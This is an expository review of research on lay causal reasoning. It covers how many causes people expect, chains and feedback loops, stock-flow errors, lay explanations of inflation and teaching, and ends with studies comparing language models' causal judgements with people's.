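Subject matter is a poor guide to how many causes people expect a single event to have, though. In Experiment 1d, people estimated 35 causes for the ground opening up and 11 for a child missing his father.

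Experiment 5 kept the event the same and changed its description. People read about ten conditions, including low self-esteem, depression and compulsive gambling. They were told that research had shown half of the conditions to be purely physical processes in the brain, and that the other half were psychological. People estimated about eight fewer causes when they read the physical description. Everyone saw both kinds of description, so some may have noticed the contrast and answered accordingly. But differences between the events themselves, which could explain the gap between a burning house and a depressed teacher, can't easily explain this result.

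### Chains and converging causes

In Experiment 3, 42 adults chose which of two diagrams best showed the causes of an event, a linear chain or several causes converging on the event. For effects, the choice was between a chain and a common-cause diagram, in which several effects branch out from the event.

People chose a chain to describe the causes of 64.86% of physical events and 38.90% of psychological events. They chose a chain for the effects of 54.14% of physical events and 38.84% of psychological events. They therefore usually saw a psychological event as having several converging causes and several separate effects.

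The preference for chains in physical events is less well established. In Experiment 4, each of 214 adults judged a single event, and the share choosing a chain fell to 51% for physical events and 23% for psychological ones. Across the two experiments, people consistently expected psychological events to have converging causes but were more evenly divided about physical events.

Participants in Experiment 4 then saw their chosen diagram again with one cause highlighted, and estimated how likely the event was if that cause was present. The average estimate was about 51% for chains and 38% for converging causes. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people think of chains as more deterministic, meaning that each cause makes its effect closer to certain. But they accept that people may have imagined the highlighted cause acting alone. If someone thought the event needed all of the converging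 causes, any one of them would seem weak by itself.

They also suggest that people may estimate fewer causes for physical events because they think of chains, though they acknowledge showing only a correlation. A chain can contain as many causes as a set that converges on one effect, so the explanation works only if people leave some links out of the count, perhaps by naming only the first or last.

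Participants also couldn't express more complicated expectations, because they had to choose between two diagrams. For example, a house might burn down because a faulty wire made a spark that lit the curtains, while dry weather and a broken smoke alarm made the fire worse. Neither diagram combines a chain with converging causes in this way.

Neither diagram contained a loop, so someone who thought that the teacher's low mood and poor sleep were making each other worse had to pick a chain or converging causes. Most of the sentences also described a change, whereas homeostatic explanations account for why something lasts. Experiment 5 did include lasting conditions, but its questions were only about the number of causes and effects. To find out whether people expect homeostasis, an experimenter could add a circular diagram and ask why the teacher is still depressed a year later.

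People may not read causal diagrams as researchers do. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang in which people spent 100 rounds learning about three variables. The probabilities people stated afterwards predicted their choices well, but the graphs they drew predicted neither their choices nor those probabilities.

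### Expectations at work

If people expect fewer causes in physics than in social life, this should affect which explanations they accept. Johnson and colleagues tested this with unfamiliar examples, such as ultraviolet waves with two abnormal patterns and a volleyball team with two unusual strengths. In each case, either one cause or a pair of causes could explain both features. When the causes always produced their effects, the average rating on a scale from −5 (one cause) to 5 (two causes) was −2.76 for physical systems and −1.81 for social systems. Ratings for biological systems and artefacts fell in between. People preferred one cause in every domain, but the strength of that preference varied.

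These expectations may come from experience. Ambuehl and colleagues describe hierarchical models of learning, in which people learn both about particular systems and about what systems of that kind are usually like. For example, someone who has seen many firms succeed through several interacting causes will expect the same of the next firm. An experiment by Lucas and Griffiths, which Ambuehl and colleagues also review, suggests people can learn such expectations quickly. After training on a system in which the effect required two causes together, participants largely ignored it when a new candidate cause failed to produce the effect alone, since that cause might have needed a second one.

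### Guessing at unseen causes

People also need a way to guess what the causes are. Dündar-Coecke, Goldin and Sloman (2022), in *Causal reasoning without mechanism*, propose that people use a domain-matching heuristic, a rule of thumb that a cause and its effect probably involve the same kind of mechanism. If a phone stops charging, for instance, someone who knows almost nothing about phones will still suspect an electrical fault.

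The researchers asked 14 adults to sort 42 devices by how they worked, to identify the kinds of mechanism people recognise. A statistical analysis grouped the devices into mechanical, chemical and electromagnetic clusters. Each participant had made about 12 groups, so the three clusters are partly the researchers' simplification.

In the next study, 51 adults imagined machines that changed the shape, colour or temperature of objects. They ranked physical pressure, a chemical reaction and an electric current as possible explanations. The matching cause was ranked first by 73% of people for shape, 88% for colour and 53% for temperature. Guessing would give 33% in each case. Among 88 children aged 8 to 17, the figures were 75%, 76% and 69%. Another group of adults did about as well when predicting the effect from the cause.

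Dündar-Coecke and colleagues argue that children are unlikely to know enough about machines to work out the answers. But an eight-year-old needs no detailed knowledge to realise that pressing something changes its shape. Some of the later questions are also poor tests of the heuristic. In one, nearly all the children said a square block wouldn't go into a round hole because it was too big, but the only other answer offered was that the block and the hole were different colours.

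When asked what caused a house fire, two thirds of the children blamed a wool sweater near a lit fireplace, and the rest blamed an air conditioner plugged into an extension cord. The researchers point out that extension cords often start fires, while wool resists burning. The majority's answer matched the chemical nature of fire but was probably wrong.

The final study used the same pair of causes for two effects. In one question, someone had treated a stain on a sweater with either bleach or steel wool, and the sweater was now either discoloured or full of holes. Across all such questions, 100 adults chose the matching cause 63% of the time. This rules out a general preference for one of the causes, though people may simply know that steel wool makes holes.

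The heuristic is about single links, so it doesn't predict whether people will arrange several causes in a chain or have them converge. It fits Keil and Wilson's proposal that the links of a good explanation should all be of the same kind. The heuristic might also explain why people estimated fewer causes for low self-esteem when they read that it was a process in the brain. If they then considered only physical causes, they would leave out harsh parents and failed exams. But Dündar-Coecke and colleagues found that people also match domains when predicting effects, so the same description should have reduced the estimated number of effects too, and it didn't.

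People may fill in missing links as well as missing causes. Ambuehl and colleagues report a suggestion by Stephan and colleagues about products with several harmful effects. People who are told that a shaving cream causes ingrown hairs and skin irritation may assume that the ingrown hairs make the irritation worse. This adds a link between two effects of a common cause, which could make sound reasoning look like a Markov violation.

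### Inflation in people's own words

Open questions avoid the problem of giving people ready-made diagrams. In November 2021, when American inflation had reached 6.2%, Andre, Haaland and colleagues asked 1,029 members of the public and 111 academic economists, "Which factors do you think caused the increase in the inflation rate?" (*Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, 2026). Research assistants turned each written answer into a causal graph. The table compares the two groups.

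| | Households | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Causes in the graph (average) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Causal links in the graph (average) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Named supply chain problems | 30% | 58% |
| Named government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Named loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
| Named government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Named price gouging | 8% | 0% |
| Named both supply and demand, among those who named either | 34% | 77% |

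The experts' accounts were larger even after the researchers controlled for response time and word count. Experts also included more intermediate steps. Households often attributed inflation directly to the pandemic, while experts were more likely to say that the pandemic led to supply problems or government spending, which then raised prices. When the researchers grouped similar household accounts, about a third fell into groups where the main cause, and often the only one, was the pandemic, government mismanagement or price gouging.

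The averages also limit how many accounts could have contained a common cause. If every cause in an account leads to inflation, each needs at least one arrow, so an average of 2.5 causes requires at least 2.5 arrows. The households' graphs averaged only about 0.3 arrows above the minimum, and so did the experts'. A common cause needs at least one extra arrow because it has more than one effect, as the pandemic does if it leads to both supply problems and a labour shortage. At most three or four accounts in ten can therefore have included one. The question encouraged accounts without common causes, because it asked for the factors behind a single event.

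Andre and colleagues report that virtually no household described a loop, whereas in the research on categories most people drew loops when they had to connect a list of features. The task may explain the difference, since asking what caused an increase directs attention to how it began rather than to what keeps it going. The coding may also hide some loops. One household answered that producers raise prices to cover the higher wages that workers will want because of the rising cost of living. This answer describes a loop from prices to wages and back to prices, but the coding scheme lists it as an example of a single factor, inflation expectations.

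Two research assistants independently coded each answer as a graph. When one included a particular factor, the other did too 88% of the time, and for a particular link the figure was 77%. But Ambuehl and colleagues calculate that the two produced identical graphs for only 51% of answers. When one coder's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's graph was identical only 21% of the time. The researchers reviewed every disagreement before settling on a final graph, but the data are still much better evidence of which causes people named than of whether people arranged those causes in a chain.

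The accounts seem to affect how people reason. In a later experiment, participants read an explanation of inflation based on either government spending or the energy crisis, and then a high or low forecast of future government spending. Only those who had read the spending explanation expected significantly more inflation after the higher forecast.

### The same pattern with a different middle

People can disagree about the direction of an effect while using the same causal pattern. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,500 households and 1,500 experts about how economic shocks would affect inflation and unemployment. Most households expected higher interest rates to raise inflation, while most experts expected the opposite. According to the review by Ambuehl and colleagues, households tended to think that firms would pass on their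 higher borrowing costs, whereas experts thought that people would spend less. Both accounts are chains from interest rates to prices, so the disagreement comes from the middle link.

Households may also favour their chain because its steps run in a consistent direction. Higher rates raise costs, and higher costs raise prices. The experts' chain includes a reversal, because higher rates reduce spending. Ambuehl and colleagues describe research by Bharti and Sussman in which consumers preferred products whose causal chains ran in a consistent direction. For example, people liked a supplement better if it increased alertness by increasing the production of a hormone than if it did so by reducing it. Nobody has shown that this preference explains the households' choice, but a dislike of reversals could also make negative feedback harder to accept, because negative feedback always involves one.

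## How students and experts explain systems with feedback

Foxes eat rabbits, so more rabbits lead to more foxes, and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits. An explanation that covers only one of these effects leaves out the feedback. Students meet similar feedback loops in biology, economics and engineering, and researchers have studied how students explain them.

### A disturbance in a food web

White (1997), in *Naive ecology*, described a simple food web and asked people how to bring about a stable change in it and what various disturbances would do. People tended to judge that the effects of a disturbance weaken as they spread from where it began. White named this the dissipation effect and pointed out that real food webs don't typically behave this way.

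The standard textbook model of predators and prey shows how wrong this expectation can be. Suppose that rabbits multiply at a rate of 50% a year when left alone, and that each fox eats 1% of them a year. It then takes 50 foxes to hold the number of rabbits steady. Suppose also that 1,000 rabbits are just enough food for fox births to match fox deaths. If better grass raises the rabbits' growth rate to 75%, it takes 75 foxes to hold them steady. But the rabbits still balance at 1,000, because with any more than that the foxes would keep multiplying. The two populations circle around this balance point, but their long-run averages match it. Better grass therefore raises the average number of foxes and leaves the average number of rabbits unchanged, even though it helps the rabbits directly.

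In *The dissipation effect*, White (1999) found that people made the same judgements with or without a diagram of the food web, and whether they predicted one year ahead or ten. The effect did vary with the structure of the web. Three further experiments by White ruled out the explanation that people expect effects to fade because they are less sure about distant species. Such an expectation would be reasonable, since the first event in an uncertain chain is a poor guide to the last. White originally suggested that people have acquired mistaken beliefs about ecology, or that they reason by analogy with more familiar physical systems in which effects do die away, such as ripples on a pond.

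Children may not follow a disturbance even that far. In studies by the education researcher Tina Grotzer, seven-year-olds were less likely than nine- and eleven-year-olds to notice indirect effects without help, but all three age groups often ignored or rejected them. Anyone who stops at the direct effect, or expects the effect to fade after a few steps, will probably not consider how it feeds back to where it started.

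### Balance without a mechanism

Many people believe that ecosystems regulate themselves. Pacific Standard's *Belief in 'Balance of Nature' Hard to Shake* quotes a 1990 article by the journalist William K. Stevens, who described the classic idea that an ecosystem stays in equilibrium and returns to it after a disturbance. Stevens reported that many scientists had given up this idea, but according to the magazine, the public still held it nearly two decades later. People can evidently find homeostasis plausible without having in mind any feedback loop that would produce it.

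In physiology, a student asked why we shiver may answer that the body needs to warm up. This explanation is teleological, meaning that it cites a purpose. A mechanistic explanation would trace the feedback loop from the nerve cells that detect the cold to the brain and the shivering muscles. The teleological answer isn't false, but it leaves out these causal steps, so the student can't use it to predict that someone whose nerves fail to detect the cold will not shiver, even if they need the warmth. *Undergraduate students’ perception of cardiorespiratory physiology during exercise* notes that students and instructors attribute some of the difficulty of the subject to teleological reasoning.

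*Advancing physiology education by understanding the multiple dimensions of homeostasis* describes Phys-MAPS, a test of core concepts for introductory and advanced undergraduates, whose developers concluded that "students at all levels struggle with the concept" of homeostasis. Poor teaching may be partly to blame, since some physiologists complain that courses oversimplify homeostasis. A recent editorial, *Innovative technologies and pedagogical strategies reshaping medical physiology education*, describes work by Kuang and Naik, who identify gaps in how the concept is understood and taught and propose introducing it progressively at different levels of study.

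### How full is the shop?

Feedback usually works through a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the heat in a body or the number of rabbits in a field. Researchers call this quantity a stock, and whatever adds to or takes away from it a flow. A stock rises whenever the inflow is larger than the outflow, even if the inflow is shrinking.

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students a picture of a bath and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to draw how the amount of water changed. Fewer than half got it right, although students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) averaged 83% on the simplest version.

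Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, used an even simpler problem about people entering and leaving a department store. The table shows their 12-minute version, with a bottom row added to count the people inside.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
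| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Inside, compared with the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

Participants said when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest. The most people enter in minute 4 and the most leave in minute 11. The store is fullest after minutes 6 and 7, just before departures overtake arrivals. It is emptiest at the end, because the net outflow after the peak is larger than the net inflow before it.

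In the original version, 173 graduate students from MIT and Harvard, all of whom had studied calculus, saw a line graph covering 30 minutes. About 95% correctly identified when the most people entered and when the most people left, but only 44% knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to say that the store was fullest when arrivals most exceeded departures (minute 2 in the table) and emptiest when departures most exceeded arrivals (minute 9). Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls in step with its flows.

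They then changed the task to see what would help.

| Version | People | Knew when the stock was highest | Knew when it was lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, line graph | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| 12 minutes, line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table of numbers | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written out in words | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| 30 minutes, water in a bath | 13 | 23% | 31% |
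| 30 minutes, distance between two cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |

The last two groups were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Another 18 students there did no better with the store (22% and 17%). A bath is about as familiar as a stock can be, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main problem, though 13 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from familiarity.

Cronin and colleagues' conclusion that the display made little difference seems too strong. They compared the bar graph with the 12-minute line graph, where the gap could just about be chance. But students with the bar graph also did much better than the original class (69% against 44%), and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. The two classes took the test in different years, and the 12-minute version was simpler as well as drawn differently. Still, the result gives some support to *Stock-flow failure can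 be explained by task format*, which argues that tasks built on graphs and coordinate systems may have hidden what people understand. But students who read the numbers in a table or in plain words still made many mistakes.

Motivation didn't help much either. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest. After learning which of their answers were wrong, only 4 of the other 27 corrected this answer on the second attempt. By the sixth, 81% had it right, but some may have found the answer by ruling out other minutes.

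The same problem arises with greenhouse gases. Cronin and colleagues explain that people were emitting them about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising even if emissions fell somewhat. Most adults in earlier experiments thought that if emissions fell, the amount would fall too.

None of these tasks involves feedback, so feedback can't be what made them hard. But someone who makes this mistake will also misread a feedback loop. As a cold room approaches its target temperature, a heater that responds to the remaining gap produces less and less heat, while the room keeps getting warmer. A person who expects the temperature to rise and fall with the heater's output will think the room is already cooling.

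### Recognising a loop in another subject

People can fail to notice a feedback loop as well as misjudge how it behaves. In *Expertise Effects on Sorting Strategies of Causal Phenomena*, the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Benjamin Rottman (2006) used a card-sorting task to study whether people notice loops. They wrote 25 cards describing real phenomena, one for every combination of five subjects, such as economics, and five causal patterns, such as negative feedback. Five cards, each with a different subject and pattern, served as examples. Participants put each of the other 20 with the example it went with best, or in a pile marked "Other".

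A card about predators and prey could therefore go with another card about biology, or with a card from a different subject that also described negative feedback. Neither choice is wrong, because the task measures which kind of similarity people notice or think important. Students taking introductory psychology mostly sorted by subject, while students of physics and integrated science mostly sorted by causal pattern, though both tendencies were only just statistically significant. When the researchers analysed which cards tended to be sorted together, the science students' cards fell into five groups, one for each pattern. The psychology students' cards fell into four subject groups, because they combined mechanical and electrical engineering.

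The fuller study, *Causal Systems Categories* (Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater, 2012), found the same difference. Kessler, Proske and colleagues (2023) report in *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* that the science students in that study also recognised the patterns in subjects they didn't specialise in, such as economics. Rottman and colleagues suggest that scientific training makes causal structure easier to see. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because people who already notice such patterns may be more likely to choose physics. Goldwater et al. (2021) make a related proposal about geoscience, where a few causal principles explain very different phenomena. They expect experts who remember phenomena by these principles to think of distant analogies without prompting.

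Novices do better when the task draws attention to loops. In *Spatial analogies pervade complex relational reasoning*, Cooperrider, Gentner and Goldin-Meadow (2016) gave adults two example cards, one about a stock market bubble (positive feedback) and one about predators and prey (negative feedback). Before any teaching, the 19 people in the analysis correctly sorted 62% of 11 new cards by kind of feedback.

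They then studied a one-page lesson for three minutes and explained it to someone else. Although the lesson contained no concrete spatial images, they each made about 25 gestures that gave some part of the system a place or a movement, such as raising a hand for an increase or moving it between two spots to show one population affecting another. They used spatial words for the same ideas only about six times. Some built a model of the whole system in the air. People can evidently picture a loop fairly quickly once someone has described it, which makes it more puzzling that they so seldom offer one themselves.

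### Four accounts of the difficulty

The cognitive scientist Michelene Chi argues that people have a schema (a mental template) for direct causes, in which identifiable agents bring about a result step by step, and that they wrongly apply it to emergent processes. When dye spreads through water, for example, each dye molecule moves at random, and the spreading emerges from all the movements together. Students often say instead that the molecules head towards the clearer water.

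Mitchel Resnick, who studies how people learn with computers, describes a "centralized mindset" in which people who see an orderly pattern assume that somebody or something is in charge of it. For instance, they think that a flock of birds follows a leader, or that a traffic jam must have an accident at the front, although both can form from individuals reacting to their neighbours.

Grotzer and her colleague David Perkins attribute the problem to the limited range of causal models that most learners know. People are used to simple chains, so they also use them to explain cyclic systems, such as predators and prey. On this account, students mainly need to learn new causal patterns rather than overcome a deep misconception.

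Another possibility is that people lack the relevant facts or can't keep enough of them in mind. A student who has never heard of temperature-sensitive nerves can't include them in an explanation, and a loop with several variables is hard to imagine all at once.

These accounts can all be right about different cases. Chi's and Resnick's explain little about the department store, which has no emergent pattern to misunderstand and doesn't need a leader. They are also about slightly different things from feedback. A thermostat is a feedback system with an obvious controller, so it should be easy on Resnick's account, while predators and prey regulate each other without a controller. The brain controls body temperature, so the lack of a controller can't be why students find that example hard.

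Lack of knowledge explains the stock-and-flow errors poorly, because the students had studied calculus and the task supplied all the numbers. Limited working memory is little better as an explanation, since students whose line graph covered 12 minutes did not do reliably better than those whose graph covered 30. Both explanations remain plausible for errors in physiology, where students have much more to know and keep track of.

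### What teaching changes

If people lack a pattern, teaching it should help them, including in subjects the lesson didn't cover. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested students taking an introductory MIT course on stocks, flows and feedback. By the ninth class, they had spent two 80-minute sessions on stocks and flows and completed an assignment on them. They then saw graphs of people entering and leaving a store and drew how the number inside changed. Sterman compared 167 of them with students who had done the same task on the first day of the previous year's course.

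| | Wrong before the course (2007 class) | Wrong after most of the course (2008 class) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant flows | 21% | 15% |
| Inflow changing in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Inflow following a curve | 64% | 41% |
| All versions | 46% | 25% |

The share of all students whose drawing copied the shape of a flow fell from 32.6% to 12.7%. Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the classes had similar backgrounds, and before the course began the 2008 students had done about as badly as earlier classes on a similar problem. So a few hours' teaching can nearly halve the errors, which counts against the idea that they come from a fixed limit on what people can hold in mind.

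Other attempts have had less success. Sterman describes a 90-minute course by Kainz and Ossimitz, after which average scores on the simplest bath problem rose from 36% to 54%. But only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and the weaker ones may have skipped it. Pala and Vennix found that after a course, students did better on the department store task, no better on a climate problem, and worse on a manufacturing problem. Jensen used the most relevant test of feedback, a computer game in which players try to balance populations of rabbits and foxes. Fifteen students of system dynamics succeeded about as often as engineers and first-year students. With groups this small, Jensen could easily have missed a real benefit, but the result suggests that someone can learn to draw a stock correctly and still be unable to control a system with feedback.

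Micah Goldwater and Dedre Gentner tried to teach people the common cause, the common effect, the chain and positive feedback, but not negative feedback. Learners read explanations that labelled the causal pattern in each example, then compared two examples of the same pattern from different subjects and matched up their parts. For instance, a learner might work out which component of an electrical circuit corresponds to which event in history. Combining explanation and comparison was the most effective way to get novices to sort new cards by causal pattern.

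Kessler and colleagues repeated this training with German speakers aged 18 to 35. They replaced positive feedback with a similar idea, a quantity that increases itself. Before any teaching, only 4 of the 183 participants sorted at least 9 of 12 cards by causal pattern. Some of the others then received Goldwater and Gentner's training, some received a tutorial on how each pattern behaves, and some received both.

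| Teaching | Extra cards sorted by pattern | Sorted at least 9 of 12 by pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.6 | 16% |
| Tutorial | 2.3 | 15% |
| Both | 4.9 | 37% |

Even after both lessons, most people didn't sort mainly by pattern. Practice may explain some of the gains, because the control group never sorted cards a second time. And participants chose the length of their session, which determined the teaching they received, so those who got both lessons may have been keener from the start.

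The researchers also tested whether seeing the patterns helps people solve problems. Participants explored ten simulated systems, drew a causal graph of each, and then tried to bring its variables to target values. On average, neither the training nor the tutorial improved their results. Those who had become pattern sorters did better than those who hadn't, but the teaching may not be the reason, since more able or more careful people would probably do well at both sorting and problem solving. The seven people who became pattern sorters after the training alone drew 71% of the graphs correctly, compared with 55% for the whole sample, but they reached the targets in only 54% of the systems, about the same as everyone else. This suggests that recognising a pattern isn't enough to control a system that has it.

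These teaching experiments fit Grotzer and Perkins's account best, because lessons in a few general patterns changed what people noticed in unrelated subjects. But they don't directly test that account against Chi's or Resnick's. A direct test would require separate lessons on emergence, leaderless systems and causal loops, followed by the same problems for everyone. Thermostats and food webs would make good problems, because a lesson on leaderless systems should help with food webs but not thermostats, while a lesson on loops should help with both.

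It is also unclear how long the gains last. Sterman tested students about a week after their assignment on stocks and flows was due, and Kessler and colleagues tested theirs in the same session as the teaching. In physiology, *Undergraduate students' perception* cites a study by Cliff and colleagues in which working through case studies corrected 36% of students' misconceptions about breathing. The best evidence of a lasting effect concerns a related skill. Kessler and colleagues describe a programme that taught people to find regularities and general rules in sets of examples. Six months later, those who took it were still better at applying such rules to new material.

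## Language models given the same causal problems

Many people now get explanations from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models largely on text that people wrote, so the models may have picked up people's errors in causal reasoning. Psychologists have looked for those errors by giving the models problems from earlier experiments on people.

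### Two causes of one effect

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested language models on common-effect problems that Rehder and Waldmann had given to 48 students. In one problem, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Each prompt contained the background, the two causal links, some facts about a particular society and one question. One question was how likely high urbanisation is, from 0 to 100, if mobility is high and interest in religion is low. The eleven questions came in versions about sociology, economics and the weather.

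All four models dated from 2024 or earlier. Each gave the effect a higher probability when more of its causes were present, but they differed on the questions people tend to get wrong. The middle columns of the table cover cases where the effect had occurred.

| | Kept the causes independent | Lowered one cause if the other was present | Raised one cause if the other was absent | Correlation with people's answers |
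|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | Weakly | Weakly | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Barely | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | No, raised it | Strongly | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Weakly | Strongly | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | No, raised it | Barely | 0.39 |

Only GPT-3.5, the oldest model, treated the causes as related before the effect was known, and its Markov violation was larger than people's. The other three models rated each cause about 50% likely whether or not the other cause was present. None of the four fully met both conditions for explaining away.

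Gemini's answers were the most similar to people's overall. People get many of these questions roughly right, so a model could resemble them by reasoning well, without sharing their errors.

The problems don't state how common the causes are or how strong the links are, so no single number is correct. Dettki and colleagues therefore fitted causal Bayes nets to each set of answers by finding the probabilities that matched it best. The nets' predictions correlated about 0.88 with the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.83 with Claude's, 0.77 with the students' and 0.50 with GPT-3.5's. These correlations measure whether the answers are consistent with one another, not whether they are true of any real society. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle.

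The researchers also fitted the mutation sampler to the answers. They estimated about four samples per question for the students and 26 to 44 for the three better models, so many that the starting states would hardly matter.

The ranking of the models isn't very stable. In a February 2025 preprint of the same study, Dettki and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and Claude explained away but Gemini did not. Gemini's correlation with people's answers was only 0.37. The example prompts in the two versions are worded differently, and only the later version specifies Gemini 1.5 Pro, so either the prompt or the model could account for the change.

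### Allowing for other causes

In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) gave the eleven problems to more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 30 model settings, 27 showed explaining away and 24 showed more of it than people did. GPT-5 accounts for several of the 30 settings, with different amounts of reasoning and detail.

The measure was also more lenient than before. It is the probability of one cause when the effect is present and the other cause is absent, minus its probability when both the effect and the other cause are present. People scored 0.09. A model can pass by raising its estimate when the other cause is absent, even if it doesn't lower that estimate when the other cause is present.

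Dettki summarised each set of answers with a noisy-OR model, which assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. The strength of a cause, m, is its probability of producing the effect when present. The leak, b, is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. With both causes present, the effect fails to occur only if both causes and the leak all fail, so its probability is

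1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

If a cause is absent, its bracket drops out. The table shows what an accurate reasoner would conclude under two sets of assumptions, when each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred.

| Leak | Strength of each cause | One cause, if the other is absent | One cause, if the other is present | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 95% | 52% | 0.43 |
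| 0.4 | 0.5 | 64% | 55% | 0.09 |

Settings with strong explaining away and no Markov violations had leaks of at most 0.1 and causal strengths of 0.75 to 0.99, as in the first row. The other settings had larger leaks and mostly weaker causes.

The second row gives the same score as people's. Weak explaining away in these problems therefore isn't necessarily an error, because someone who suspects that mobility has many other causes should explain away only a little. This reasoning doesn't apply to Rottman and Hastie's students, whose data showed no sign of other causes. It also doesn't justify Markov violations, since the two causes stay independent whatever the leak and strengths are. The models made such violations in eight settings when they answered without reasoning first.

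### Irrelevant text and more reasoning

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested whether models' answers change when prompts are altered in ways that shouldn't matter. In some prompts they replaced names such as "urbanisation" with random strings of letters and digits. In others they inserted irrelevant text, either mock Latin or sentences from one of the other stories. Models answered each version directly and after step-by-step reasoning, which made eight conditions. The study again covered more than 20 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

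Most models made no Markov violations. Adding irrelevant text made violations more common, though still less common than in people. It also weakened explaining away in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost identically in all eight conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was erratic unless it reasoned first.

More reasoning didn't help every model in Dettki's December 2025 study. It slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini and worsened Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations.

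Nobody has given people the altered prompts, so we don't know whether irrelevant text would distract them more or less than it distracts the models. The original prompts also didn't specify whether the stated causes were close to sufficient. Most models answered as if they were, while people left more room for unmentioned causes. A model that relies only on the stated causes will do well on a puzzle but may be overconfident about a real society.

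### When the model has to find the pattern

The researchers chose the graph in all these problems, so correct answers don't show that a model would describe a common effect if simply asked why mobility is high. It might instead name a single cause or describe a chain. The problems also use only one pattern, so they can't show whether models handle some patterns better than others.

There is a little evidence on chains and common causes. Dettki and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Keshmirian and colleagues, in which people judged the same causal link to be stronger when it was the second step of a chain than when its cause also had another effect. Language models did the same when the researchers set them to give sufficiently varied answers. Similarly, Bes and colleagues' students drew stronger conclusions from chains. The model results suggest that models can share a human tendency that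 the common-effect problems don't test.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested whether people and models could discover how causes combine. Participants could place any of four objects on a machine, see whether it switched on, and repeat this as often as they liked. They then said which objects switched the machine on, and whether any one of those was enough or all were needed. The table shows how often they got everything right. Each figure comes from 51 people or 24 runs of a model.

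| | Any one enough | All needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

People and all six models did worse when the machine needed all the causes. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study with a similar result, and attributes it to a bias that models share with human adults towards disjunctive rules, in which any one cause is enough. But the causes are also harder to find when two are needed, because testing objects one at a time then produces no effect, while the same tests would identify every cause if one were enough.

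Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse than the best people on conjunctive rules, but they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 clearly beat the average person, and its successful conjunctive runs took slightly fewer tests than people's (10.4 against 11.2).

### Explanations in the model's own words

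Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked models to write hypotheses and checked whether these were the simplest that explained the observations. The hypotheses were about invented categories rather than causes, but the choice is similar to choosing between one disease and two. For example, if some rats and some squirrels are mammals, a model could propose that all rodents are mammals, or propose one rule for rats and another for squirrels.

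The models often explained every observation without finding the simplest set of hypotheses. A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.4 and o3, which did better than an older model, Llama 3 70B, but had the same weakness. When there were few levels of categories, their hypotheses nearly always explained the observations but matched the simplest set noticeably less often. As the researchers added levels, the rate of matching the simplest set fell faster than the rate of explaining the observations. Some models repeated an observation as its own explanation.

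Lombrozo's participants in the Zorg experiments showed the opposite tendency, often choosing one disease when two were more probable. But they were choosing from a list, while the models had to come up with the general rule.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) comes closest to testing which causal explanations models produce freely. It turns their free-form answers to counterfactual questions into causal graphs. Answers that covered more causal elements did not necessarily trace the causes any deeper, and models differed in how they organised the elements. These measures describe the size and depth of an explanation, but counting the common causes, common effects and loops in the same graphs would show much more directly which patterns models favour.

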